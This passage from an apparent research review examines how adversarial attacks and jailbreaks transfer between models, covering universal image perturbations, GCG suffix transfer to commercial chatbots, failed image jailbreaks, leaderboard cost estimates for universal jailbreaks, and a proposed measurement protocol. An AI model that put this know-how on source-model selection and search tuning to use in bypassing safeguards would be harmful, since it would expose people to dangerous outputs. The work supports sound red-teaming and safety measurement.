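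These mixtures could be enormous, but a later result shows that about s·log s circuits are enough for a nearly optimal mixture against opponents of size s. Each circuit has a size of about s, so the mixture's total size is about s², ignoring logarithmic factors. This is why the winning side needs roughly the square of its opponents' resources.

If the value is low, the attacker's mixture is the transferable attack, much like a library of attacks from which the attacker draws at random. If the value is high, the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier and keeps the winning mixture for the flagging rule. The defender tosses a private coin to decide whether the rule flags what the mixture would flag or flags inputs on which the mixture and the classifier disagree. Only one label can be correct, so when the mixture is right, any disagreement means the classifier is wrong.

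Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss also construct a task on which the attacker wins. Every natural input contains one bit in plain form and the same bit encrypted, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. A model can learn the task by reading the plain bit. The attacker replaces the plain bit with a random one, so the model is wrong half the time. No small defender can notice the mismatch without breaking the encryption.

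### Where the theorem stops

In a generative task, an input can have many valid answers, so two correct answers may differ. The proof then fails because disagreement no longer implies an error. The theorem's conclusion itself also fails when the advantage is slightly less than quadratic. The counterexample is a task built from a long computation that nobody can shortcut. Each input is a stage of the computation, and a valid answer is a stage far enough past the input. Encryption hides how far along an input is.

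A published model can get only about as far in the task as the computation done in training allows. An attacker feeds the model its own answers until it fails, then encrypts the input on which it failed and sends it. No published model of the allowed size is safe from this attack. But a defender who does new computation after receiving the input can continue from that stage, so no attack fools every defender. The construction relies on several cryptographic assumptions. Whether every generative task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic advantage is still open.

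Chat models are generative, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Even for classifiers, its guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, it promises one of two outcomes:

- An attack makes every small defender err on at least 10% of inputs, while the defender's flag rate changes by less than 1 percentage point.
- A defence either errs on less than 25% of attack inputs or flags them at a rate that differs by at least 0.005 points.

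The sizes are also far from practical. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem provides an attacker of 10²⁴ gates against defenders of 10¹² gates, although a much smaller attacker might be enough. The theorem has no perturbation budget and doesn't describe how success falls as an attack has to work on more models, so it can't supply a tradeoff curve for real models.

### One network's perturbation on five others

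The 2016 study of universal perturbations contains an early measurement. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a perturbation on each of six networks and tested it on the other five, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The fooling rates were:

| Built on | Same network | Other five, range | Other five, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% | 50.4% |
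| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% | 47.1% |

On average, the fooling rate fell from 84% on the network used to build the perturbation to 52% on the others. The drop was smallest between similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and perturbations built on either one fooled the other on about 73% of images.

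A perturbation's success rate on its source network was a poor predictor of how well it transferred. The VGG-19 perturbation had the lowest rate on its own network but the second-highest average on the others. An attacker who chose the perturbation with the highest rate on its source network would have picked VGG-F's, which did 11 points worse than VGG-19's on other networks.

The same perturbations lost at most 1.9 points on held-out images, so switching networks weakened them much more than switching images. But the comparison is uneven because each search used 10,000 images and only one network. In the same study, a perturbation built on a single image and then enlarged fooled at most 45% of other images, though that test used the ℓ2 norm. So a perturbation built on one network seems to transfer to other networks about as well as one built on one image transfers to other images.

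### More source models for the same effort

To make an attack work on many models, an attacker can search for it on several models at once. This matters most for targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) cites an older method whose transferred perturbations produced any wrong label on up to 87.9% of images, but the chosen label on at most about 20%.

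Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, built targeted, input-specific perturbations on between 1 and 64 image classifiers, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Success on classifiers outside the set followed a simple formula, where T is the number of source models:

success rate = α·log T + C

Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 32 to 64 models helps about as much as going from one to two. The formula can't hold for every T, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

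Every search ran for 40 steps, but each step needs a gradient from every source model, so the search on 64 models took roughly 64 times as much computation as the search on one. The formula therefore doesn't separate the effect of using more models from the effect of using more computation. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that simple averaging stalls with many models because the models' gradients point in different directions and cancel out. Search methods designed to reduce this conflict avoided the problem.

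The closest thing to a test with fixed effort is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*. They also made input-specific perturbations, with a budget of 16 and ten search steps, but accepted any wrong label. One search used the same four source models at every step. Another drew four at random from a pool of 20 at each step, which takes the same time and memory. A third used all 20 at every step, at five times the cost. With a standard search method, the average success rates on eight other models were:

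| Source models | Models per step | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 72.6% |
| 20 | 4 | 88.4% |
| 20 | 20 | 93.2% |

More variety alone added 15.8 points, and five times the computation added only another 4.8. The gain from variety was smaller with stronger search methods. Across the eight methods tested, it ranged from 3.0 to 15.8 points and averaged 8.5. The biggest improvements came on two vision transformers, whose architecture differs from that of all 20 source models. With the standard method, success rose from 55% to 77% on one and from 52% to 79% on the other.

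A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Attacks built with three fixed source models had a 30.8% success rate on four defended networks. Drawing three models at a time from a pool of four raised the rate to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. Adding the fourth model to the pool therefore gave nearly all the benefit of using it at every step.

On images, then, an attacker can gain a good deal of transfer without searching for longer. Yang and colleagues don't report whether success on the source models fell as more were added, so the experiment doesn't show whether covering more models weakens the attack. It also used perturbations made for single images, and there seems to be no equivalent test for universal suffixes.

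Building an attack on extra models helps only if the models are different enough. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network that differed only in the random seed. They built universal perturbations on one, three, five or seven copies. Success on the remaining copies was similar to or slightly lower than on the source copies, and it didn't seem to depend on the number of source copies.

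### GCG's transfer results

Zou and colleagues made the best-known attempt to transfer suffixes. They built two suffixes on two Vicuna models, and a third on those two plus two models from another open family, Guanaco. All three searches used 25 requests and ran for 500 steps. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests to commercial models of the time:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
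|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two source models, better of two suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Four source models, one suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Up to four suffixes in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These models are long out of date, so the rates don't describe current ones, but the pattern is still informative. Adding the Guanaco models raised success on Claude 1 by 35 points and lowered it on GPT-4 by 5. The drop on GPT-4 may not be real, because it is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, and the two-model row is favored by reporting the better of two suffixes. The four-model search also took about twice as much computation, so the gains can't be attributed to the variety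 of models alone.

Joining three suffixes into one longer string greatly increased success on GPT-3.5 but reduced it on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. According to Zou and colleagues, the long string often confused GPT-4, which then responded with a request for clarification. A larger length budget can therefore hurt an attacker who has to use all of it, but not one who is free to choose a shorter suffix.

For the last row of the table, the attacker tried the three short suffixes and the joined one on each request until something worked, making up to four attempts. This raised success on GPT-3.5 from 47% to 87% and on PaLM-2 from 36% to 66%, so the suffixes must have worked on partly different requests. The PaLM-2 rates also reflect a lenient criterion, because a request counted as a success if any of eight sampled replies complied.

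Searching longer eventually made transfer worse. During the four-model search, the loss on the source models dropped quickly, then levelled off. Success on the commercial models rose over the first half of the search and declined over the second. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the source models. The loss on the source models doesn't show when transfer starts to decline, so an attacker who can't test on the target has no direct way to tell when to stop.

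The choice of source models mattered too. Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. But the suffix with the best average result across a range of commercial models was built on models trained on Claude's answers. A source model's resemblance to one target may explain some results, but not the overall pattern.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

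Transfer can also fail almost completely. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open vision-language models, searching for images that would make a model comply with harmful text requests. An image built on one model always worked on that model, across many requests, but had little or no effect on any other, even when the two models shared the component that processes images or the one that processes text.

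They then optimized each image on a set of eight models. Each image worked on all eight, including on held-out requests, but did not work on any model outside the set. The search reached the same loss as a search on a single model in about as many steps, though each step needed more computation. There was no sign that covering eight models weakened the attack on any of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that, apart from the source model, only its near-copies were vulnerable to an attack image. They used another AI model to score how harmful and helpful the replies were. The score reached about 87.5% on the source model. On models with the same starting point and some additional training data, it rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. When they trained the source model for longer, the image gradually lost its effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was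 about 40%, compared with 30% for an image that wasn't an attack.

Searching for attacks using eight near-copies of the target gave almost the maximum score on most targets. It failed completely on a target with the same components but a different training procedure. Similarity therefore mattered more than the number of source models, though the study has no exact definition of "highly similar".

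Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give an attacker's search too much freedom. There are vastly more possible images than 20-token suffixes, so the search can find an image that works on eight models at once by exploiting quirks that other models don't share.

Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation. They distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to its representation, the list of numbers that encodes the input internally. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input, but the second network's representation is a rotated version of the first's. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally, but making the same change to both representations affects the outputs differently, because the rotation changes what each direction in the representation encodes.

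When a representation with H numbers is randomly rotated, the typical effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first. With H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Gupta and colleagues argue that a vision-language model effectively treats text as its input and an image as a change to its representation.

They built suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, then tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% for a single suffix and tended to be higher on models with the same language component. Text attacks can therefore transfer between models of this kind, but not reliably.

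They also attacked language models with "soft prompts", lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words. These did not transfer, as the theory predicts, but a soft prompt also gives the search far more freedom than a suffix does, which could also explain the result. Image classifiers are better evidence for the distinction between inputs and representations, because pixel perturbations also give the search enormous freedom, yet many of them transfer.

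The failure also seems specific to jailbreaks. Liu, Chen and colleagues built perturbations using a set of image encoders, the components that turn pixels into representations, and report over 90% success against GPT-4o. Their attacks were input-specific and targeted what the model recognises in an image, which is a different task from getting it to answer a request it would normally refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that a better search might find transferable jailbreaks.

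### Transfer between recent language models

Success rates reported in 2025 and 2026 vary widely, even for suffixes built on a single model. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used GCG to build universal suffixes on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 200 requests. The suffixes succeeded on 44% of requests to Llama-2-7B itself. On seven other models, the rates ranged from 6% on Gemma-7B to 79% on Mistral-7B and averaged 52.5%, which is higher than the rate on Llama-2-7B.

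This doesn't mean that transfer strengthens an attack. Llama-2 refuses more than most of the other models, so a suffix that partly works on it may work easily on them. Some requests might also have succeeded without a suffix. A modified version of the search, with the same number of steps, raised the average success rate on the seven models to 69.7% and the rate on Llama-2 to 78.7%.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar imbalance. Suffixes built on a version of Llama 3.2 transferred better to a less strongly aligned Qwen model than suffixes built on Qwen transferred to Llama. This is consistent with what the experiments on Jev suggested, that a difficult source may force the search to find a stronger attack, but none of these studies tests that directly.

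Suffixes also transfer better between models that come from the same pretrained model. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, studied merged models, which developers make by combining the parameters of several versions of one pretrained model. Suffixes designed for such a family succeeded on 61% to 89% of attempts against unseen members, depending on the family. They succeeded much less often against families with a different pretrained model. Within the family, ordinary GCG suffixes built on the pretrained model succeeded on 11% to 24% of attempts, and an ensemble version of GCG ranged from 0.4% to 43.6%.

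However, a suffix can fail to transfer even between closely related models if the developer has defended one of them. *Snare* (2026) tested whether suffixes transferred between base models and versions defended with a small set of additional trained weights. Transfer was near zero in both directions, despite the identical architecture.

Transfer to newer commercial models is lower but not negligible. *JailBound* (2026) built attack prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and reused them unchanged on other models. Averaged over two sets of requests, the prompts succeeded 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on GPT-4.1 and 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3, the rates were 41% and 44%. The lower rates on the commercial models could be due to better training or to filters around the models, and the experiment can't separate the two.

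### Does breadth across models cost more?

An attack seems to lose little strength by covering more models, as long as the attacker can search on all of them. The image jailbreaks covered eight models as easily as one. Adding models mainly increased the computation needed for each step, and drawing a few models at a time can reduce that increase.

Image attacks lose much more strength on unknown models than text suffixes do. The 2016 perturbations lost about 32 points on new networks but almost nothing on new photographs. The image jailbreaks almost entirely failed on new models, though they still worked on new requests.

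The answer is less clear for text. GCG's suffix for Vicuna worked on 98% of held-out requests, whereas suffixes built on Vicuna models worked on only about a third of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But those targets were also harder to attack, so the drop reflects both transfer and the difficulty of the target. A fair comparison needs a suffix built directly on each target. Mazeika and colleagues made this comparison and found that the suffix built on four models did as well on average as suffixes fitted to the targets, while sharing a suffix between requests lowered success by 9 points. Weak searches may have hidden some of the loss from transfer, but this experiment doesn't support the idea that making a suffix work across models always weakens it more than making it work across requests.

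Part of the difference on images arises because attackers have far more images than models to work with. Liu, Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attack's shortfall on new models shrinks in proportion to 1/T when the T source models are a random sample of the possible targets. The same reasoning applies to inputs. An attacker can easily collect 10,000 photographs, but rarely has more than a few dozen suitable models, and those models are not a random sample. Many share an architecture, training data or a pretrained ancestor, and the target may share none of these with them.

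Defenders can also change the model after the attacker has finished searching, as the retraining experiments show, but they have little control over the attacker's requests. An attack that works on thousands of inputs may therefore stay useful only until the next update. To survive the update, it must work on a model that didn't exist during the search.

An attacker who knows all the possible targets in advance may gain nothing from using one attack for all of them. A library can hold a separate attack for each model, which avoids giving up strength on one model to work on others. A single attack for all models is mainly useful when the attacker can't tell which model is answering, can't make several attempts, or has never had access to the target.

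## Evidence from deployed chat systems

Developers of commercial chatbots keep their models' parameters secret and often add filters that screen requests and replies. Most outside testers therefore try prompt templates and report how much money or time it took to find a universal one, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Neither of the two main testers, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, has published figures for both a universal attack and an attack on a single request against the same system, so their results don't show how much more money or time the universal attack takes.

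### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. They built their templates from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced tester specified another 500 by hand. The templates were fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the models' answers, so the test didn't cover search methods such as GCG.

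The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Testing every template on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so Timm and colleagues used three stages:

1. They tried each template on eight requests from each domain. It advanced in a domain if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests from the same domain, and at least half had to succeed.
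3. They ran the remaining templates on all 72 requests, where the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak meant 54 successes.

The first stage takes only 60,000 prompts per model and loses few good templates. A template with a true success rate of 75% across requests has about a 97% chance of passing.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random templates | Universal, of 500 expert templates |
|---|---|---|
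| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's templates were universal about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random templates were universal only 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, so the attacker's experience mattered more than the choice between these two models. Experience made no difference on the other two models or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, where neither search found a universal template.

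However, the expert didn't find new kinds of weakness. Across the ten combinations of the two vulnerable models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert templates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly left out building blocks that had little effect or made a template worse.

### How many domains one template covers

A template needs to pass in only one domain to count as universal, so the number of domains in which it passes measures breadth more directly. The universal templates from the random search tended to pass in a single domain, while many more of the expert's templates passed in three or more.

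No template passed in all five domains on Grok 4.5, because neither search found one that was universal in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore misleading in describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok across every domain tested. That figure is the average cost of finding a template that passes in at least one domain.

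The 75% threshold mixes breadth with strength, so the scarcity of broad templates in the random search is not clear evidence of a tradeoff between them. A template that works on 80% of chemical requests and 70% of cyber requests passes in only one domain, although it works almost equally well in both. A slightly stronger template would pass in both without being any less specialized. The expert's templates had higher average success rates, which may be the main reason they covered more domains.

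Strength and breadth can rise together in this way without violating the risk inequality, because the leaderboard compares shared attacks only with one another. Testing for specialization would require building the best possible templates for one domain and measuring how much strength they lose in the others. Timm and colleagues didn't do this, and the expert did not tune the 500 templates to any particular model or domain.

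The results for individual building blocks suggest that specialization would sometimes help. Some building blocks raised success rates on both vulnerable models in every domain, but others raised them only in some domains and had little effect or lowered them elsewhere.

### What the dollar figures measure

The reported average cost of finding a universal jailbreak is about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal templates it found. Multiplying each average by the number of templates gives a total of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

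An attacker may need only one jailbreak, though, and 63 variations on one idea are less useful than 63 different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend before finding the first one. This attacker tries each template on 8 requests, tests the survivors on 103 in total, and stops at the first success. The estimate is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R,

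where

- c is the average price of one attempt
- s is the average probability that a template survives the first 8 requests
- N is the number of templates in the pool
- W is the expected number that would pass both tests
- R is a correction for near-duplicates, equal to 1 if the working templates are all distinct and larger if they share building blocks

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of templates pass the first test, and 20 in 1,000 would pass both. The attacker goes through 50 templates, averaging 17.5 attempts on each, so the 875 attempts cost $87.50. If the working templates overlap so much that R is 2, the cost doubles to $175.

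The estimates for the two vulnerable models were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

An attacker who skipped the short test and ran every template on 103 requests would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much in the domains where universal templates existed.

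The two ways of counting give the same results for which models are easier to break, but not for which domains are. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber was Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak, but under the formula cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The correction for near-duplicates could explain this, if many of the working cyber templates share the same few building blocks. The formula also discounts templates that only just reach the threshold.

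Neither figure measures the added difficulty of finding a broader template. The estimated cost falls when Timm and colleagues raise the success threshold from 60% to 90%, even though a template that works on 90% of requests also works on 60% and so can't be easier to find. The estimate falls because the formula includes the tests needed to confirm that a template meets the threshold. Its sample-size rule requires 142 requests at a threshold of 60% but only 25 at 90%. The saving on tests evidently outweighs the greater rarity of templates that pass.

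### When the search finds nothing

When there is no universal template, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then replace W with 3, using the statistical rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. This gives a cost of "over $14,200" for every domain on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on the two weaker models. Because the figure is the same in all these cases, it can't be used to tell which of the models that resisted is more secure.

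This lower bound holds only for an attacker who draws templates at random from the same pool. Finding no working template in 1,000 draws is still compatible with a true rate of almost 0.3%, which would be about 300,000 working templates in a pool of 100 million. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers might find one for much less than $14,200, or might spend more and find nothing.

GPT-5.6 Sol could be broken by other means. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from it. Their article appeared on August 3, less than a week after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the report did not come from a rival.

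Errors in judging the replies further weaken the null results. The automatic judges agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 replies and rarely counted a failure as a success, but they missed 23.6% of the true successes. If they missed the same share for every template, a template would need to work about 98% of the time to reach the 75% pass mark. In biology they missed a third, so even a perfect template would score about 67% and fail.

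The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the expert search found ten universal templates for biology on the older Grok 4.3. The human-labelled sample was also deliberately balanced between successes and failures on the vulnerable models, so its error rates may not hold for the strongest templates. But the absence of biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be partly due to the judges' errors as well as the safeguards.

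Developers have released newer models since. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, the November 2026 results for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon show that a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of succeeding on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance on chemical weapons was 1.4%. These rates can't be compared with the leaderboard's counts, because a rate of 6.2% could mean that about one attack in 16 always works and is therefore universal, or that every attack works on about one request in 16 and none is universal.

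### Hours of expert time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that they found one for every system they tested. Unlike FAR.AI's test, AISI's also checked accuracy, and the information the jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

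AISI's best-known figure comes from comparing two models released six months apart, both tested on requests related to biological weapons. Finding an attack took 10 minutes of expert time for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The attacks worked about equally well, so the comparison measures the effort needed to find an attack of roughly constant strength.

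But the two times measure different kinds of work. On the first model, the expert used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the offline work that somebody else had done to discover it. On the second, the expert had to do the offline work of developing a new attack. Part of the 40-fold difference thus reflects the lack of a ready-made attack on the second model. This still helps the defender, but the advantage could disappear as soon as someone publishes an attack.

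In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that finding a universal jailbreak for one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and each figure depends on the skill and luck of a small team.

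A jailbreak that covers several domains has to get past the safeguards in the best-defended one, so it takes at least as long to find as a jailbreak for that domain alone. On the model in Davies's example, a jailbreak for both biological misuse and other harms would take at least 5 hours. Most of the extra time over a 10-minute jailbreak would be due to the stronger safeguards on biology, so an attacker who targeted only biology would need it too. Longer search times for jailbreaks that cover more domains are therefore not enough to show that breadth itself makes a jailbreak harder to find.

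According to AISI, the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much work companies put into them. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

Outsiders can't easily use bounty programmes to compare the difficulty of narrow and universal jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a prize reflects what the company is willing to pay for a jailbreak, which need not match the effort of finding it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that participants must sign confidentiality agreements and that the companies grade submissions by criteria they don't disclose.

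### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Most of these tests count only universal jailbreaks, but a narrow one had far greater consequences in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security organizations. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) and *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported the shutdown the next day.

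The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be a reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that such a standard would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. Government agencies, outside organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the release, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

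The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but rejected harmless programming requests more often.

Most of the public evidence in this dispute comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The finding that weaker models could do the same is the most useful part of its defence, because others with the Amazon report can check it.

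The episode is also about the closest thing to a comparison of narrow and universal attacks on one deployed model. Thousands of hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, while a narrow one came to light within three days of release. This fits the idea that universal jailbreaks are harder to find, but the comparison is badly matched. Nobody has said how long the Amazon researchers worked, and they were not trying to elicit the same things as the earlier testers. Anthropic also regards what they obtained as borderline, within the safety margin it creates by setting its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak for something clearly dangerous could be much harder to find.

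Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or take a lot of resources to produce. In effect, it tried to widen the gap between universal and input-specific attacks, as shared adversarial training did for the street-scene network. Whether that is a good aim depends on how much harm a narrow jailbreak can do.

### Narrow or universal

The case for counting universal jailbreaks is based on how attackers would use them. Davies describes them as a way to carry out harmful projects that need many exchanges with a model, rather than to get a single toxic reply. Over that many requests, a universal jailbreak can save time even if it takes much longer to find than a narrow one. Universal jailbreaks are also easy to share, so people with no skill at finding them can use published ones.

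However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that narrower jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains. An attacker who needs only one working exploit does not need a template that also works for questions about explosives. They also warn that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves and have an incentive to understate it. A company that reports only universal jailbreaks could have none to report while many narrow ones still work.

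The disagreement rests on how many different refusals an attacker must get past to complete a harmful project, and whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Universality affects only the first. The Amazon method, however narrow, might have been worrying if it had unlocked something that only Fable 5 could do. A template that works on all 72 requests in a domain may give an attacker little extra help if a freely available model answers them just as well.

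Anthropic's own proposal for grading jailbreaks goes some way toward accepting this. Developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it scores a jailbreak on four criteria, as Anthropic described it in June:

- how much capability the user gains over existing tools
- how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
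- how easily other people could obtain the technique

Breadth is only the second of these four criteria, so a narrow jailbreak could still score highly on the other three. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

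Scoring breadth separately would also help researchers study its tradeoffs. A 75% pass mark sorts jailbreaks into two groups, and measurement error can put a borderline one in the wrong group. If testers instead published each jailbreak's success rate in every domain and how long it took to find, others could check whether broad jailbreaks are weaker or slower to find.

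## How to measure the tradeoff curve

Four quantities affect how often an attack succeeds: the number of inputs that share it, its budget, the cost of the search, and the number of attacks the attacker may try on each input. The thing to measure is therefore a surface,

P(s, ε, C, k),

where P is the success rate when s inputs share each attack, the budget is ε, the attacker spends C on searching, and the attack library holds k attacks. A published curve is one slice of this surface. The experimenter varies one quantity and fixes the others, or lets them drift without recording them.

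*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) contains two such slices for universal perturbations, with the same total search effort for each method. One plots success against the number of inputs used in the search, and the other plots it against the ℓ2 budget. Larger budgets raised success, but on one dataset, using more inputs in the search barely changed success on unseen inputs. The measured slope can therefore be steep along one axis and nearly flat along another.

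For the best possible attacks, P can't rise as s doubles, by the sharedness chain, and it can't fall as ε or k grows, because the attacker can leave the extra allowance unused. A measured surface that slopes the other way points to sampling error or to a search that missed better attacks.

### Two distances between two curves

Measuring the tradeoff requires two curves of success rate against budget, one for input-specific attacks and one for a universal attack, with the search cost and library size held fixed. The budget ratio compares the budgets at which the two curves reach a chosen success rate q, and the success gap compares their success rates at a chosen budget. A binary search like that of Mummadi and colleagues can estimate the two budgets in the ratio.

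The budget ratio suits images, where the budget can take almost any value and the main question is how visible the perturbation has to be. It remains informative when both attacks almost always succeed and the success gap is close to zero. But it is undefined if the universal attack never reaches q, and it is coarse for short suffixes because their length can only change by whole tokens.

The success gap is more useful when something outside the experiment fixes the budget, such as a web form that limits the number of characters. Researchers should publish both success rates along with the gap, since a gap of 12 points could mean 12% versus 0% or 88% versus 76%.

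### A protocol

An experiment that keeps the four quantities apart could go as follows:

1. Fix a list of inputs without near-duplicates, the target models and their settings, and one test of success.
2. Divide the inputs at random into a building set, a selection set and a test set.
3. Search for a separate attack on every test input. Then divide the test inputs into random groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the whole set, and search for one attack per group. Record how often each attack works on its own group.
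4. Search for attacks on 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on inputs from the building set. Choose among the candidates on the selection set, and record how often the chosen attack works on the test set.
5. Repeat the searches at several budgets, from several random starting points.

The groups produce a fitted curve, which measures success on the inputs used to find each attack and should fall as more inputs share an attack. The building set produces a held-out curve, which measures success on new inputs and usually rises as the search sees more inputs. If the group searches are good, the best possible universal success rate lies between the two curves. Weak group searches can make the fitted curve too low, in which case the best possible rate may lie above both. A wide gap between the curves means the attacks overfit or the building set is too small.

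Search effort needs to be matched in two ways. Suppose there are 200 test inputs and a separate search for one input uses c units of computing. In the first comparison, every value of s gets the same total of 200c, so a group of 50 gets 50c. This shows what an attacker with a fixed amount of computing can achieve, but each separate attack gets far less searching than the universal attack, as happened on Jev. The second comparison should therefore give each input's own search as much computing as the universal search, or 200c. That would take 40,000c for the whole test set, so this comparison may have to use a random sample of 20 inputs.

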